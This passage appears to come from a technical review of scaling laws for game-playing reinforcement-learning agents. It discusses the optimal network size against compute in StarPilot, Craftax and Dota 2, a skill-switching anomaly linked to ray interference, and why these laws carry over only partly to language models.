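Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps played, and the other symbols are constants. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second shrinks as E grows. The best network size grows as compute to the power 1/(1 + a/b), which is 0.5 when a and b are equal. The fitted exponents were 0.40 to 0.65 in three simple video games, including StarPilot, and about 0.76 in a one-on-one version of Dota 2. In these games, the best network for a given amount of compute was smaller than in generative modeling, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

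Zheng and colleagues found powers of 0.44 for Starpilot and 0.43 for Craftax, both within the first range. They used an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of future reward (the critic), and measured a network's size by the arithmetic operations it needs per frame. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 2.7 times larger and trains on about 3.7 times as many frames, so most of the extra compute should go to playing more. At ten times the compute used to fit it, the law predicted the best size to within 3% in Craftax and overestimated it by 31% in Starpilot, with little loss in performance.

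The exception came at the low end of the Craftax budgets, where a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and won again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the cause was a switch between two skills. Agents first learned to fight enemies, which is fairly easy and earns rewards. Entering the dungeon below earns more but is harder to learn, because stone surrounds the entrance. Agents that learned to enter it stopped fighting, because the way down from the first level is already open, while on most levels an agent must defeat eight enemies to open it.

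The success rate for entering dungeons rose as the rate for fighting fell, which is consistent with this account. An agent that replaces one skill with another does not need a larger network to retain both, and a smaller network can be trained on more frames with the same compute.

Zheng and colleagues compare this to ray interference, a problem that Schaul and colleagues described in 2019, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. It can happen because an agent's behavior determines its training data. An agent that heads straight for the dungeon fights less often, so it gets less practice and reward from fighting, and its fighting skill declines further. This explanation remains a conjecture because Zheng and colleagues did not test it by changing the game or the algorithm.

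The scaling laws for games mostly do not carry over directly to pretrained language models. They are used to choose the size of a network that learns only from play, whereas developers fine-tune a language model whose size was fixed in pretraining, and the laws do not include the compute used for that pretraining. Game agents also start with random behavior at every size, so the laws cannot describe the advantage that a larger language model gets from a better starting policy.

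Interference may also affect language-model training, though more weakly. Nguyen and colleagues cite the same 2019 work for their winner-take-all effect. But most language-model training draws its problems from a fixed list, so a neglected problem keeps reappearing even if the model rarely samples a correct answer to it. A game agent that changes its route may stop encountering some situations altogether. Language models that act as agents over many steps are more like game agents, because their earlier actions determine which situations they encounter later.
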